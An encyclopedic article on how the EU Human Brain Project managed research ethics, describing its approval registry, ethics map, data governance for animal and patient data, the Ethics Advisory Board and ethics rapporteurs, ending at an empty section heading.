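# Ethics management, the Ethics Advisory Board and ethics rapporteurs in the EU Human Brain Project

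## The Human Brain Project and the ethics rules it worked under

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European research programme in neuroscience and computing that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. The European Commission funded its core as a "flagship", a type of grant for very large research efforts lasting about ten years. The Commission funded only three flagships, according to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (Stahl and Bitsch, 2023). The HBP's founders wanted to use computing to combine knowledge about the brain from different branches of neuroscience, and eventually to reproduce some of the brain's abilities in machines. The project left behind EBRAINS, a digital infrastructure that gives researchers access to brain atlases, data sets, simulation software and supercomputers.

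Much of the Human Brain Project's work falls under research ethics law. Its scientists experimented on rodents and monkeys, scanned healthy volunteers, cut and imaged the brains of dead people, and analysed hospital data. A single line of research could also fall under more than one set of rules. Researchers at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences built an implant that sends visual patterns directly to the visual cortex. The project's 2023 closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, reports trials in monkeys and then tests with a small number of blind people. Work on monkeys needs an animal licence, while tests on people need approval from a committee that protects human subjects. Different authorities normally grant these permissions.

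To keep track of all this, the HBP built its own compliance system. It consisted of paid ethics staff who followed up approvals, an independent Ethics Advisory Board, and scientists in each research division, called ethics rapporteurs, who acted as ethics contacts. The system supplemented the existing committees and licensing authorities.

### Size, money and phases

Counts of the project's partners vary by source and date. CORDIS, the EU's public database of the research it funds, lists a coordinator and 116 participants for the first phase, with institutions as far away as Montreal, Wenzhou and Okinawa. The Human Brain Project brochure lists 155 core partners in 19 countries at the project's end in 2023, plus 33 associated organisations from 15 countries. William Knight, who worked on the project's ethics compliance at De Montfort University in Leicester, wrote in an essay for Bitsch's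 collection *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) that more than 145 institutions across more than 45 countries were involved at various points in the decade. The brochure's two groups cover at most 34 countries, and Knight does not explain his higher figure.

The funding figures are even more confusing. In 2013 the Commission announced an award of about €1 billion over ten years, a figure that remained in use. It was a target for the whole enterprise, and the EU never meant to pay all of it. Stahl and Bitsch describe a core budget of more than €400 million, which national and other sources were supposed to top up. The European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, a report on the project's last big meeting in March 2023, also puts EU funding at more than €400 million over the decade. The project's own final total is €607 million "including partner contributions",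 which suggests that partners added roughly €200 million and that total funding fell short of the €1 billion target.

Official documents are inconsistent about how much of the €607 million was EU funding. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the Commission, describes the whole sum as EU funding. The brochure's wording and the lower EU figure both suggest that only part of it was, and the lower figure is the safer estimate of what European taxpayers spent through the Commission.

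The funding came in four phases:

- October 2013 to March 2016, the "ramp-up" phase. The Commission gave €54 million towards costs of €72.5 million.
- April 2016 to March 2018, with €89 million from the Commission, according to Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*.
- April 2018 to March 2020, when the project concentrated on joining experimental data to simulation.
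- April 2020 to September 2023, with €150 million, a sum that Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) gives. Most of the effort now went into turning EBRAINS into something that would outlive the grant.

Each grant brought a new work plan, so the list of research that the ethics staff had to check changed every two or three years. For most of its life the project consisted of twelve subprojects (CORDIS lists thirteen at the start), each covering an area such as the mouse brain, brain simulation or medical data. In April 2020 the HBP regrouped them into nine work packages. These were divided into tasks, the smallest planned units of work, and Knight counts over 100 tasks in the final phase. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) coordinated the consortium until a Brussels-based non-profit, also called EBRAINS, took over in 2021.

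In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the Commission criticizing the Human Brain Project's governance and scientific approach. A mediation followed, and in February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger board. According to Pipa and colleagues, the project also brought cognitive neuroscience back in and narrowed its aims. These reviews and reforms also expanded the ethics staff's job, and the project appointed one ethics manager for the entire consortium.

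### How research ethics ordinarily works

Before running a study on people, a scientist writes a protocol that sets out whom the study will recruit, what will happen to them and what they will be told. A research ethics committee, usually attached to a university, hospital or region, reviews the protocol before the study starts. Its members weigh the risks to participants against what researchers could learn, check that the consent form is honest and readable, and approve the protocol, refuse it or ask for changes. Approval covers only that protocol, so the committee may have to review the study again if the scientist later wants to do something different with the participants or with material collected from them.

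EU Directive 2010/63/EU requires scientists to obtain authorisation from a public authority before experimenting on live vertebrates. The authority weighs the likely suffering against the likely benefit, and asks whether the scientists could do without animals, use fewer of them or hurt them less. The directive takes effect through national laws, and countries organise the licensing differently, so the decision may fall to a regional office or a national ministry. Switzerland, home of the HBP's first coordinator, is outside the EU and has its own animal law, under which the cantons issue the licences.

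Personal data come under a third body of law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, about a month into the HBP's third phase, and governs information about identifiable living people throughout the EU. Health data get extra protection. Organisations may use them only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Replacing names with codes generally does not exempt data from the law while somebody still holds the key. The GDPR replaced separate national laws, but it lets member states add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so some national differences remain.

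The Commission adds a further check on research it funds. Under Horizon 2020, the EU programme that financed the HBP from 2016, applicants declare the ethical issues their work raises, and independent experts screen the proposal. If the experts see a serious issue, they can ask for a fuller assessment and set requirements, for instance that a laboratory submit its animal licence before the experiments begin. These requirements become part of the grant contract, and the Commission can send reviewers back during the project to see whether the grant-holders have met them. The reviewers check that the project has the permissions it needs and can prove it, but they do not grant permissions themselves.

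### Why a large consortium strains these rules

The arrangement works fairly well for one laboratory running one experiment. The scientist knows the committee, the committee knows the local law, and the paperwork fits in a single folder. Three former members of the HBP's advisory board, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, write in Bitsch's collection that neuroscience had mostly been done in small units that had to follow standard procedures. "Big neuroscience", they add, raised questions that those procedures did not cover, including conflicting laws and the sharing of very large data sets.

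In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital in one country scans volunteers with approval from its local ethics committee. A team in a second country wants to add the scans to a shared brain atlas, and a modeller in a third wants to build a simulation from the atlas. The hospital's committee approved the scanning, perhaps years before anyone thought of the atlas. It isn't obvious who should decide whether the consent forms allow the later uses, because no single committee reviews all three steps. If the modeller works outside the EU, the law on sending personal data abroad also applies.

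The HBP could expect dozens of such chains because its purpose was to share data. It designed some of its technology to avoid the difficulty. Hospitals install its Medical Informatics Platform software on their own machines, so that outside researchers can run analyses and receive pooled results while the patient records stay at the hospital. The platform was running in 30 European clinics by June 2020, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich, and in 60 hospitals by the end of the project, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

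The other difficulty was accountability. Local committees and licensing authorities each answered for their own decisions, but the Commission had signed a grant with a consortium and wanted to know whether all of the consortium's work was in order. Somebody therefore had to find out which tasks involved animals, people or personal data, which permissions each task needed, and whether those permissions existed and were still valid. Laboratories outside Europe made this harder, because EU rules also require that funded research done abroad would be legal in at least one member state.

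Data protection was a harder problem for the project than animal protection. Bernd Stahl, the project's ethics director, observed in CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical direction of the HBP for the public interest* that EU rules on animal protection, and the means of enforcing them, were well established. In 2023 Damian Eke, who worked on data governance for the project, still listed diverging interpretations of the law among its difficulties, and hoped for an agreed interpretation of the GDPR for particular uses in neuroscience.

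### Responsible research and innovation

The Commission wanted more than compliance with the law. In the early 2010s it took up the idea of responsible research and innovation (RRI), in which researchers and the rest of society steer research together so that its results are ethically acceptable, sustainable and wanted. RRI grew partly out of disappointment with earlier programmes, especially the one attached to the Human Genome Project. That programme had funded studies of ethical and social implications, but many scholars thought these had no visible effect on the science.

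The Commission's version of RRI has six themes: ethics, gender equality, governance, open access, public engagement and science education. The HBP preferred a scheme from a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, built on four activities with the initials AREA.

*Anticipate* means working out what the research could lead to, including harmful uses. The Foresight Lab at King's College London did this until 2020, partly by writing science-fiction-like scenarios with HBP scientists about how police forces, armies or intelligence services might use the scientists' work.

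*Reflect* means examining the aims and assumptions behind the research. For example, philosophers in the project asked what neuroscientists mean by "consciousness" and what that implies for patients who cannot speak.

*Engage* means bringing in people from outside. The Danish Board of Technology Foundation ran meetings with citizens and experts, and participants in its last round asked for consent forms that an ordinary European could understand.

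*Act* means changing what researchers do in light of the other three. Ethics management belongs here because it turned obligations and worries into procedures that scientists had to follow. It fits a little awkwardly, though, because the HBP chose to pursue foresight and public debate (with strong encouragement from its funder), whereas a laboratory needs a licence for an animal experiment regardless of RRI.

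All four activities belonged to one division, the Ethics and Society subproject. A group of neuroscientists, philosophers and social scientists had proposed it at a planning meeting in Paris in 2011, two years before the project began. A separate division for this work was unusual. The Graphene Flagship, which the Commission launched alongside the HBP, handled ethics in its management section, with law and finance.

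Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Brain Project*, put the division's share of the budget at about 4.5%, and EBRAINS gives a range of 3–5% over the project's life. This came to about €3 million in the first phase and about €4 million in the second. The money also paid for the philosophy, the foresight work and the citizens' meetings, so ethics management received only part of it.

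After the 2020 reorganisation, an RRI work package took over the division's central functions, and some of the philosophers and social scientists moved into the scientific work packages. Ethics management continued as ethics coordination, still led by Stahl. By then, one of the final phase's seven official objectives was an "ethically and legally compliant infrastructure".

Several groups shared responsibility for the ethics of each HBP study, but most of them had no legal say in whether it went ahead.

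| Group | Who they were | What they did | Power over a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committees and animal-licensing authorities | Local, regional or national bodies outside the project | Judged each study before it started | Could refuse permission |
| Commission ethics reviewers | Independent experts working for the funder | Checked the ethics arrangements of the project as a whole | Could ask for conditions on the grant |
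| Ethics staff | Paid members of the project | Identified ethical issues in each task, collected approvals and followed up gaps | No authority to license research |
| Ethics Advisory Board | Independent outside experts | Advised the project's governing bodies | Advice only |
| Ethics rapporteurs | Members of each subproject or work package | Passed information and concerns between their colleagues, the ethics staff and the board | None of their own |

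## Ethics management: how approvals for animal, human and data research were tracked

A paid team led from De Montfort University handled ethics management, which meant finding out which permissions each task needed and whether the scientists had them. Before a task joined the project, the team checked that local approvals existed and covered what the scientists were actually going to do. The team did not grant approvals itself, and Fothergill, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data*, describe it as "explicitly not an ethics committee". The lead scientists stayed accountable to their local authorities throughout, according to Rainey, Stahl and colleagues in *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*.

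In Bitsch's collection, William Knight, who led the compliance process, describes the minimal option of asking each lead scientist whether they had approval from their institution, yes or no. The staff rejected this because researchers might conclude that the requirements were mere paperwork. The project's early attempts at ethics management had also missed some of what its scientists were doing, which left reviewers dissatisfied, so the staff began to collect details of every task.

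### From questionnaire to registry

The procedure began with a questionnaire to every task leader. The staff based it on the Commission's self-assessment checklist for Horizon 2020 applicants and on earlier ethics reviews of the project. Much of it concerned familiar matters such as animals, volunteers and personal data, but according to Rainey and colleagues the issues also included machine consciousness and human identity.

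The staff classified the answers and attached an action to each issue. If a task leader reported animal work, for example, the action was to ask for the licence. After that, the process was mostly correspondence. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Research Ethics*, describe task leaders sending queries while the staff commented on documents and asked for clarification, until both sides understood the work in the same way. Even where the law clearly applied, it was often uncertain which rules were relevant or who could decide. The project crossed many jurisdictions, and the science moved so quickly that precedents were hard to use.

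For less routine issues, the staff interviewed research leads and managers. The staff usually brought a draft plan and revised it until the scientists agreed. The ethics rapporteurs were another source of information about their colleagues' work.

The approvals went into the ethics registry, an encrypted store on servers in the EU. An overview file listed each task and its leader, the organisation and country, the type of issue, and the status of the permission. Commission reviewers could look up a task in this file, and the staff used it to track unfinished checks.

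When a task produced data, a separate team of data curators did a second check. They compared the provider's paperwork with the registry entry before the data set went onto the project's platforms. If the two didn't match, the curators, the ethics staff and the provider had to find out why.

Fothergill and colleagues state that this double check relied on the assumption that an approval from one EU country is worth as much as an approval from another. They could not assume the same for data from outside the EU. Older data sets were also difficult, because some had passed through several institutions and no longer came with records of how the original researchers collected them. Scientists tended to assume that somebody else had already checked well-known public data sets.

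### The ethics map and issues without a licence

The registry suited issues that a permit could settle. For other issues, the staff kept an "ethics map", a chart of what the project might face. Ideas came from researchers, Commission reviews and members of the public. The ethics manager proposed additions, and the steering committee of the Ethics and Society subproject discussed them. The staff had decided against listing all expected issues in advance, a decision that Stahl later reconsidered.

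The project's ethics staff published two versions of the map. The one in Rainey and colleagues plots how likely an issue is to arise against its likely social impact. Regulated work, such as animal experiments, tended to be rated unlikely to become an issue because researchers were used to dealing with it. Unregulated work tended to score high on both scales. The map was a tool for deciding where to spend limited staff time. Although an invasive animal experiment raises an ethical question every time, a licensed one already had an authority overseeing it.

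*Managing Ethics in the HBP* (Stahl, Rainey and Shaw, 2016) contains the other version of the map, which Stahl reprinted in Bitsch's collection. It sorts issues by how far formal rules govern them and by whether they concern a specific outcome or a process. It doesn't show how urgent an issue is, but it is more useful for choosing a response. Staff can ask for proof of compliance where formal rules exist, but otherwise somebody has to write a policy or do more research first.

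Those responses took two main forms. A standard operating procedure gave general guidance on a type of issue, for use across the project. An issue action plan dealt with a specific problem that no existing procedure covered. It defined the problem, listed the affected tasks, proposed remedies, noted open questions, and set a timeline and review dates. The staff wrote these plans with the scientists concerned.

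To catch problems that its own staff had missed, the project also let anyone, inside or outside the consortium, raise a concern through a public website called the Point of Registration of Ethical Issues (PoRE). Rainey and colleagues report that the website received submissions, but don't say how many or what became of them.

Allegations of research misconduct went to an ombudsperson. In the final phase, this role was part of the management work package, so the unit that received complaints reported to project managers. Guerrero (2023), in *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP*, calls confidentiality the main ethical challenge of this arrangement. In response, the project wrote a procedure, and the managers agreed that complaints sent to the dedicated address would stay confidential. This gives weaker protection than a fully separate office would.

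### Following an animal experiment

A laboratory in an EU country that wanted to record from the brains of macaques for a Human Brain Project task first needed authorisation under Directive 2010/63/EU, which according to the European Commission also sets binding standards for housing and care. The laboratory also had to justify using monkeys. BrainFacts' *Animal Research in the European Union* explains that the directive supports both basic and applied research on them when there is a clear reason to use primates rather than another species. The directive took effect in January 2013, nine months before the project began.

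The task leader reports the animal work in the questionnaire, and the ethics staff ask for the licence. They check that it fits the planned experiment, because a laboratory may hold several licences for different work, and then record the permission in the registry. When the laboratory has recordings to share, the data curators check the paperwork again. The project's staff never weigh the monkeys' suffering against the value of the research, because the licensing authority has already done that.

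Published accounts of the compliance system contain little about the project's primate work. Knight names primate research as one of the challenges for the process but doesn't describe a case. The clearest example of such work is the visual implant that Dutch researchers tested in monkeys before trying it in blind people. Stahl writes in Bitsch's collection that animal research was of central importance at first but received much less emphasis in the final phase. Guerrero's overview from April 2023 lists no animal-welfare issue under any of the three scientific work packages. Some animal work may still have been going on with its licences in order, and the rapporteurs may not have considered it an open question.

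The licence check, however, covers the experiment but not what happens to the data afterwards. In *Time to consider animal data governance* (2023), Eke, Ogoh and colleagues wrote that they knew of no law anywhere that governs the ethics of sharing animal data. Rules on the experiments also differ a good deal between countries. For instance, the EU bans the use of wild-caught primates in research, while China allowed it before the COVID-19 pandemic. A European scientist can therefore download data from an experiment that no European authority would have licensed.

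Eke and colleagues interviewed 12 neuroscientists from several parts of the world about the governance of animal data between January 2020 and November 2021. All 12 thought that such data needed some form of governance. One described a planned collaboration with British colleagues that proved impossible because British and Japanese ethical standards didn't match. Another, based in the EU, wanted to exclude data from experiments that broke EU rules, because accepting it would almost reward researchers for working elsewhere. Eke and colleagues had invited 37 people, and those who agreed may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. The interviews show that differing standards cause problems in practice, but not how often.

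Eke and colleagues favoured a procedure that would let scientists quickly see how ethical positions differ and argue about them. They did not propose a single global standard. The procedure would help a repository explain where its data came from, but someone would still have to decide which data to refuse.

### Following hospital records

Approval for patient data was more complicated. When a hospital wanted to make records available through the Medical Informatics Platform, the project's software for analysing hospital data, the ethics staff collected the hospital's information sheets and consent forms and asked how it protected sensitive data. A specialist in human research reviewed the consent arrangements, and the project's data protection officer reviewed the handling of personal data.

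Fothergill and colleagues mention two questions that came up repeatedly in medical research: what researchers should do when they find a medical problem they weren't looking for, and who may consent for a patient who can't. The staff preferred to settle such questions case by case because local circumstances differed, although a standard answer would have saved time.

Once the paperwork is in order, the platform separates the data physically. Guerrero describes two independent servers:

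- The local server holds pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Only the hospital's own clinicians and researchers use it.
- The shared server holds anonymised data, with no codes that could lead directly back to a patient. A privacy threshold stops outside researchers from retrieving individual records.

The GDPR still covers the coded records, but the project treated those on the shared server as no longer personal and therefore outside the regulation. That position depends on whether the anonymisation works, because a record without a code is still not anonymous if a rare combination of age, diagnosis and test results identifies one person.

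Researchers in another work package worried that full anonymisation would destroy much of the data's scientific value. They suggested publishing a range around some of the true values to make people harder to identify.

Guerrero's overview describes the hospitals and research centres that own the data as "the only stakeholders responsible for ethics compliance". Under this arrangement, a hospital was clearly to blame if it uploaded records without proper consent. The arrangement also left much of the detailed knowledge with the hospitals, which may help explain why the Ethics Advisory Board admitted that it lacked an overview of the project's personal data.

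The project took years to develop common data rules. Data protection became urgent before the project launched its platforms in March 2016, and the ethics manager prompted the creation of a working group. The group's main product was the terms and conditions for the Collaboratory, a central part of the project's online infrastructure. In 2017 the Ethics and Society subproject published an opinion and action plan on data protection and privacy. According to Fothergill and colleagues, this led the project to appoint a data protection officer and set up the Data Governance Working Group, whose members came from across the consortium and wrote the project's data policy.

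Outside experts also contributed through the Human Brain Project's *Seminar* on data governance and informed consent, which produced suggestions for the standard operating procedures and data policy manuals. One question was how to improve consent procedures for unconscious people. Fothergill and colleagues mention the struggle within the project to reach consensus on even a single aspect of data policy.

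Stahl, Rainey and colleagues (2018), in *The role of ethics in data governance of large neuro-ICT projects*, analysed the data policies of 24 projects and organisations, including the Human Brain Project, and found that none explicitly addressed animal protection or informed consent. The Human Brain Project's terms did, however, forbid using its data to run nuclear facilities or air traffic control. Stahl and colleagues thought the projects had probably dealt with animal welfare and consent when they produced the data and saw no need to repeat this for later users. The Human Brain Project had its registry for that purpose, but outside users could not tell from the policy what anyone had checked.

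### The case for shared responsibility

The ethics staff had a theory behind all this correspondence. Stahl and colleagues set it out in their 2019 article, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An ethics committee decides before a study begins, using what its members know. That knowledge is partial, and nobody may yet be able to foresee some of the consequences.
2. Approval tends to end the discussion. Ethics becomes a specialist's job, separate from the research, and scientists have less reason to keep thinking about it.
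3. Committees usually assume that the aim of the research is good and examine only how scientists carry it out. This may be reasonable for research on a disease, but it is less safe for new computing technology.
4. No individual can work out alone what everyone affected by a decision would accept. This comes from discourse ethics, a theory that the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in open discussion.
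5. Discussion about the ethics of research should therefore continue while the research does, and include people other than the committee and the scientist.

Somebody has to keep such a discussion going. Stahl and colleagues call this "meta-responsibility", meaning responsibility for coordinating the responsibilities that scientists, universities and funders already have. Rainey and colleagues put it more briefly, answering "You are!" to anyone who asks who is responsible for ethics in the project.

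The second premise is somewhat overstated because, as Stahl and colleagues acknowledge, scientists must go back to the committee when unforeseen issues arise, and long studies sometimes need regular updates. The third premise is stronger for the Human Brain Project, because a committee that approves a brain scan has little reason to ask what a robotics company might do years later with a model based on it. None of this shows that discussion could replace approval, and every regulated study in the project still needed a permit.

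### Who answers when everyone is responsible?

For regulated work, the lead scientist remains accountable to a local authority, and the registry links each issue to a named researcher, an action and a timeline. This gives Rainey and colleagues a good reply to the worry that "You are!" may leave no one in particular answerable. They also cite Apel, who wanted a form of shared responsibility that would not let individuals shift their own onto institutions.

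The reply is much less convincing for issues that no authority regulates. Rainey and colleagues say that if the discussion fails, everyone who took part shares the responsibility for putting it right, but they don't explain who would make the participants do so. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and list enforcement and sanctions among the problems their approach leaves open.

According to Guerrero's overview, the project required members of its main governing bodies to declare their interests about once a year. Many treated this as form-filling, and three members of one board did not provide the information despite repeated requests. The project responded with a new policy and a better form, and had the chair of each body review the declarations.

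The same overview often assigns responsibility to people outside the team that built a tool. Once researchers release a brain model, its users become responsible for applying it properly, although the modellers must tell them about its limits. Users of the Medical Informatics Platform are likewise responsible for preventing its misuse. The robotics software's open-source licence did not allow the project to prohibit military use, so the team added a disclaimer to its website. Some of this is unavoidable with open software, but it falls far short of the continuing shared discussion that the theory calls for.

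Stahl and colleagues concede two other objections. The first is that discourse ethics is based on people talking as equals, while the project's discussions included junior researchers, senior professors and officials from the body that funded them all. They answer that this is an ideal for real conversations to aim at. The second is that a well-organised group could use an open process to obstruct research on ideological or religious grounds. They offer no solution to this and say only that any such approach will have to take the danger into account.

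### The cost in labour

Rainey and colleagues call ethics management "extremely labour-intensive", and the Commission's own ethics checks, sometimes two or three a year, added to the work. It also took up scientists' time. Stahl and colleagues admit that money spent discussing ethics is not available for science, and that some researchers already saw research ethics as a barrier to progress.

Rainey and colleagues present the labour as necessary for flexibility and hoped to reduce it by streamlining the process. Stahl and colleagues argue that a publicly funded project needs public trust, and that discussion helped settle differences between disciplines and countries. They cite results such as the privacy-conscious design of the medical platform, but accept that nobody can know how the project would have developed under a simpler system.

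Knight's defence in Bitsch's collection is more practical. Researchers may not know much about data governance or public engagement, but they know there are rules, so the compliance officer is often the first person they ask about ethics. Knight wants officers to use that first conversation to "inquire, engage and educate" by asking what problems the work raises, challenging the researcher's assumptions, and pointing them to ideas or specialists who can help. Officers need expertise and time to do this, which a tick-box system would not require.

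In *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project*, Stahl (2022) lists among the lessons of 2013–2020 that compliance tends to dominate the agenda of responsible research. Guerrero's overview reports that, even in the final phase, some researchers in the work package on brain-inspired computing and robotics didn't know what ethics support the project offered.

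## The Ethics Advisory Board and the ethics rapporteurs

The ethics staff could check whether a laboratory had its licence, but they were part of the project and did not work in the laboratories. The project relied on the Ethics Advisory Board (EAB) for an independent view and on the ethics rapporteurs for knowledge of the daily work. An outside adviser can criticise a project without upsetting colleagues, but depends on other people to find out what is happening. Rapporteurs know the research first-hand, but criticising it may upset people they have to keep working with.

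### Two committees become one

In 2014 the project appointed two advisory committees, the Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects Committee, with nine members, and the Research Ethics Committee, with six. Linnaeus University in Sweden ran their secretariat. According to its web page *Human Brain Project*, the first committee was to oversee ethical, legal and social issues at a strategic level, and the second was to help partners comply with European, national and regional law. Kevin Grimes, the project's research coordinator for ethics governance, organised the selection committee that recruited and nominated the members.

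The Research Ethics Committee lasted about a year. Despite its name, it had no power to approve studies, and a favourable opinion from it could not have authorised a study that a local committee had refused. In their essay for Bitsch's collection, the former board members Bringedal, Christen and Domingo-Ferrer call it legally superfluous, because local committees were already reviewing the research under local and national rules.

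The split also made the newer problems harder to handle. Pooling patient data from hospitals in several countries, for instance, raises research ethics questions about consent forms, as well as legal and organisational questions about conflicting laws and unclear responsibility. In 2015 the project merged the two committees into the EAB. This ended the duplication but left nine members to cover what fifteen had covered before.

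### What the board could do

The three former members describe their original mandate as "rather unspecific". The project expected general advice on ethical, regulatory, social and philosophical issues, and the committees spent their first period working out what that meant. They had few precedents, since most ethics committees deal with much smaller projects. No member was an expert in all of the HBP's fields.

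Accounts differ on who received the EAB's advice. *"Strangers" in Neuroscientific Research* (Bringedal, Christen and colleagues, 2017) names the Board of Directors, while Rainey and colleagues name the Science and Infrastructure Board, one of the project's governing bodies. The governance reform that began in 2015 probably explains the difference. The EAB could answer questions from the project's bodies or take up an issue on its own initiative, but nobody had to follow its advice.

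The Ethics Advisory Board's members were volunteers. The Ethics and Society subproject gave them organisational support at first, and in the final phase the board came under the governance task of the management work package, according to Stahl's 2022 slides. The board therefore relied on practical help from the same management it might need to criticise. Bringedal and colleagues call advisers in this position "external insiders", which seems a fair description.

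The project renewed much of the board's membership in 2020. Kristin Sandvik, a research professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), was a later member. PRIO announced the appointment in an undated notice.

The board's most visible written work was a set of joint "Opinions" with the project's own ethics researchers, on data protection, artificial intelligence and dual use (the use of civilian research for military, security or other harmful purposes). *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021) reports that some scientists questioned the ethics researchers' mandate to make recommendations and the Opinions' status as public documents. Scientists in the governing bodies later set up a project-wide working group to follow up the Opinion on dual use, and suggested a broader collaboration to follow up the one on artificial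 intelligence. These steps, and the appointment of a data protection officer after the first Opinion, are the best evidence that the board's advice had practical effects, although the board shares the credit with the ethics researchers.

### Comparison with the Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023) gives advice on how such boards should work. Outside experts drafted it in 2012, and Commission staff revised it a decade later. The HBP's leaders could not have consulted the revised version when they appointed their committees, but it is still a useful standard for judging those committees.

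| Matter | What the Commission recommends | What the HBP's board had |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A written memorandum of understanding from the outset | A general request for advice, which the members had to make specific |
| Payment | Compensation that does not depend on the outcome of the advice | None |
| Information | An overview of the whole project, with access to technical reports and licences where relevant | Mainly the issues that coordinators and team leaders submitted |
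| Contacts | Possibly a named person at each partner organisation | At least one rapporteur in each subproject |
| Independence | Experts without conflicts of interest, who do not become part of the working team | Outside experts with administrative support from the project |

The board came closest to following the guidance on contacts and independence, but even its independence was not entirely clear. Bringedal and fifteen others wrote the 2021 article, which describes them all as members of the team that researched and implemented responsible research and innovation in the HBP. The European Commission warns advisers against working so closely with a project that they become part of it, though Bringedal's involvement doesn't show that her advice on the board was less frank.

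The Commission also wants advisers to be free to report misconduct directly to the funder, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Bringedal, Christen and Domingo-Ferrer mention no such channel. Without one, a board that fails to persuade the project's leaders can do little except resign or publish.

### The former members' verdict

Neuroethics, the study of moral questions about the brain, was a young field when the project began. The advisers found that its classic questions mattered less to their work than how the HBP was organised. Christen, Biller-Andorno and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience*, note that the project had many interacting researchers from different disciplines, all accountable to a large public funder. In that setting, the advisers worried about who was responsible for what and whether information reached the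 people who needed it.

Two of the problems the former members list in Bitsch's collection concern incentives. "Optimism bias" is the tendency to expect too much of one's own project, and competition for scarce money makes it worse by rewarding large promises. "Too big to fail" means that so much depends on a project that the people involved have reason not to raise its organisational problems. The former members say they found no effective way to deal with either problem. They add that the ethics work, including that of their own committees, was probably prone to the same overselling.

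An advisory board is badly placed to fix this, because it would have to tell the project's leaders that their promises were unrealistic, and the leaders could ignore it. The 2015 governance reform took an open letter and a mediation, which suggests that such a change can need considerable pressure.

The board also lacked information. It had no overall view of what personal data the HBP's teams were collecting or where the data went, and its knowledge of consent, health, safety and the risks of new technology was similarly limited. The ethics registry could show that a task had its permission, but not where the task's data went. Because the board had only a few volunteers, it ended up restricting itself to higher-level issues that coordinators and team leaders brought to it. Its right to raise issues on its own initiative was therefore less useful than it appeared, because it couldn't take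 up problems it hadn't heard about.

The former members say they had some success and helped to establish the public reporting point for ethical concerns, the ombudsperson, and the rule that every subproject should have a researcher responsible for ethical issues. They consider these channels necessary but not sufficient.

These are the views of three of the board's original fifteen members, and they describe the board before its renewal in 2020. But the three were writing in a book that the HBP published for its closing summit, and much of their criticism is of their own work, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

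### Their remedies

The former members' first recommendation is to define an ethics committee's task before the project starts and before anyone appoints the members. Ideally, specialists in ethical, legal and social issues would write a protocol for the ethics work as carefully as scientists write theirs. The committee could still take up other issues later, but it wouldn't spend its first months working out its job.

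They also favour payment, because volunteers may put their other commitments first. They argue that paid advisers can still be independent, and the European Commission agrees as long as the fee does not depend on their conclusions. The chance to publish academic papers about the work might also motivate members, provided that the project has no control over the papers.

Paying the nine part-time advisers would buy more of their time, but however well the project paid them, they could not follow more than a hundred tasks by themselves. They would need staff of their own or reliable reports from inside the research teams.

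The last recommendation is to keep the committee's duties modest. The former members think that the social consequences of new technology are probably too large a subject for an ethics committee, and that adding them may do more harm than good by taking time from other work. The Commission, by contrast, suggests that a project might ask its board to assess societal risks. The former members' position seems more realistic for the HBP, because its board was already struggling to track the personal data and the project had separate researchers for foresight and public debate.

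### Declaring interests

A conflict of interest arises when someone who makes decisions for the project could also gain from them, for instance through a company or another employer. The board's early members wanted scientists, decision-makers and the advisers themselves to declare their interests routinely. Many members of the project's governing bodies complied only "begrudgingly", as Guerrero puts it.

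The project's governance staff then worked with the EAB on new procedures, guidelines and forms. The resulting Policy on Transparency and Management of Interests came into force in 2022, together with a new annual declaration. The aim was to make members think about their interests and recognise a possible conflict before it caused trouble. The staff also wanted to consider conflicts of loyalty, where a person has obligations to two organisations, even if they profit from neither. This matters in a consortium because many board members also work for institutions it funds.

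The chairs who reviewed the declarations found that some members still had trouble working out what to report on the new form, so some of the apparent resistance may have been confusion. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the three members who never supplied the information. Guerrero mentions no penalty for them. The EAB could help to write a better rule, but enforcing it was up to the governing bodies, whose own members were withholding the information.

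### Scientists as ethics contacts

One of the outside advisers came up with the idea of ethics rapporteurs, according to Rainey and colleagues. A rapporteur was typically a researcher who knew the subproject well and took on the extra job of considering its ethical implications. The rapporteurs told the ethics staff and the EAB what their colleagues were doing and what might cause concern, and they took advice and compliance requirements back to the laboratory. Because they were involved in the research, they kept up with changes in it.

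Stahl and colleagues call the programme a "bottom up" network in their 2021 article. This fits how information travelled, although an adviser had the idea for the programme and the ethics staff supported it. Rapporteurs also sat on the project's working groups for dual use and data governance.

By the final phase the work followed a yearly cycle, which Guerrero describes:

1. Each work package discussed its own ethical issues. The rapporteurs met as a group and took part in training on how to recognise ethical problems and harmful uses.
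2. Rapporteurs then met the EAB members with whom the project had matched them. This gave each of them a particular adviser to talk to, and gave the adviser a smaller part of the project to follow.
3. At a trilateral meeting of the work package, the ethics director and the EAB, the rapporteur presented slides on the scope of the research, its ethical challenges and questions for the future.
4. The work package updated its "one-pager", a short list of ethical issues that it revised every year.

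The trilateral meetings began in the project's first phase. They partly made up for the board's lack of information, because a scientist explained the work to the advisers in person and they could ask questions. But the meetings relied heavily on what that scientist chose to present.

### The 2023 overview

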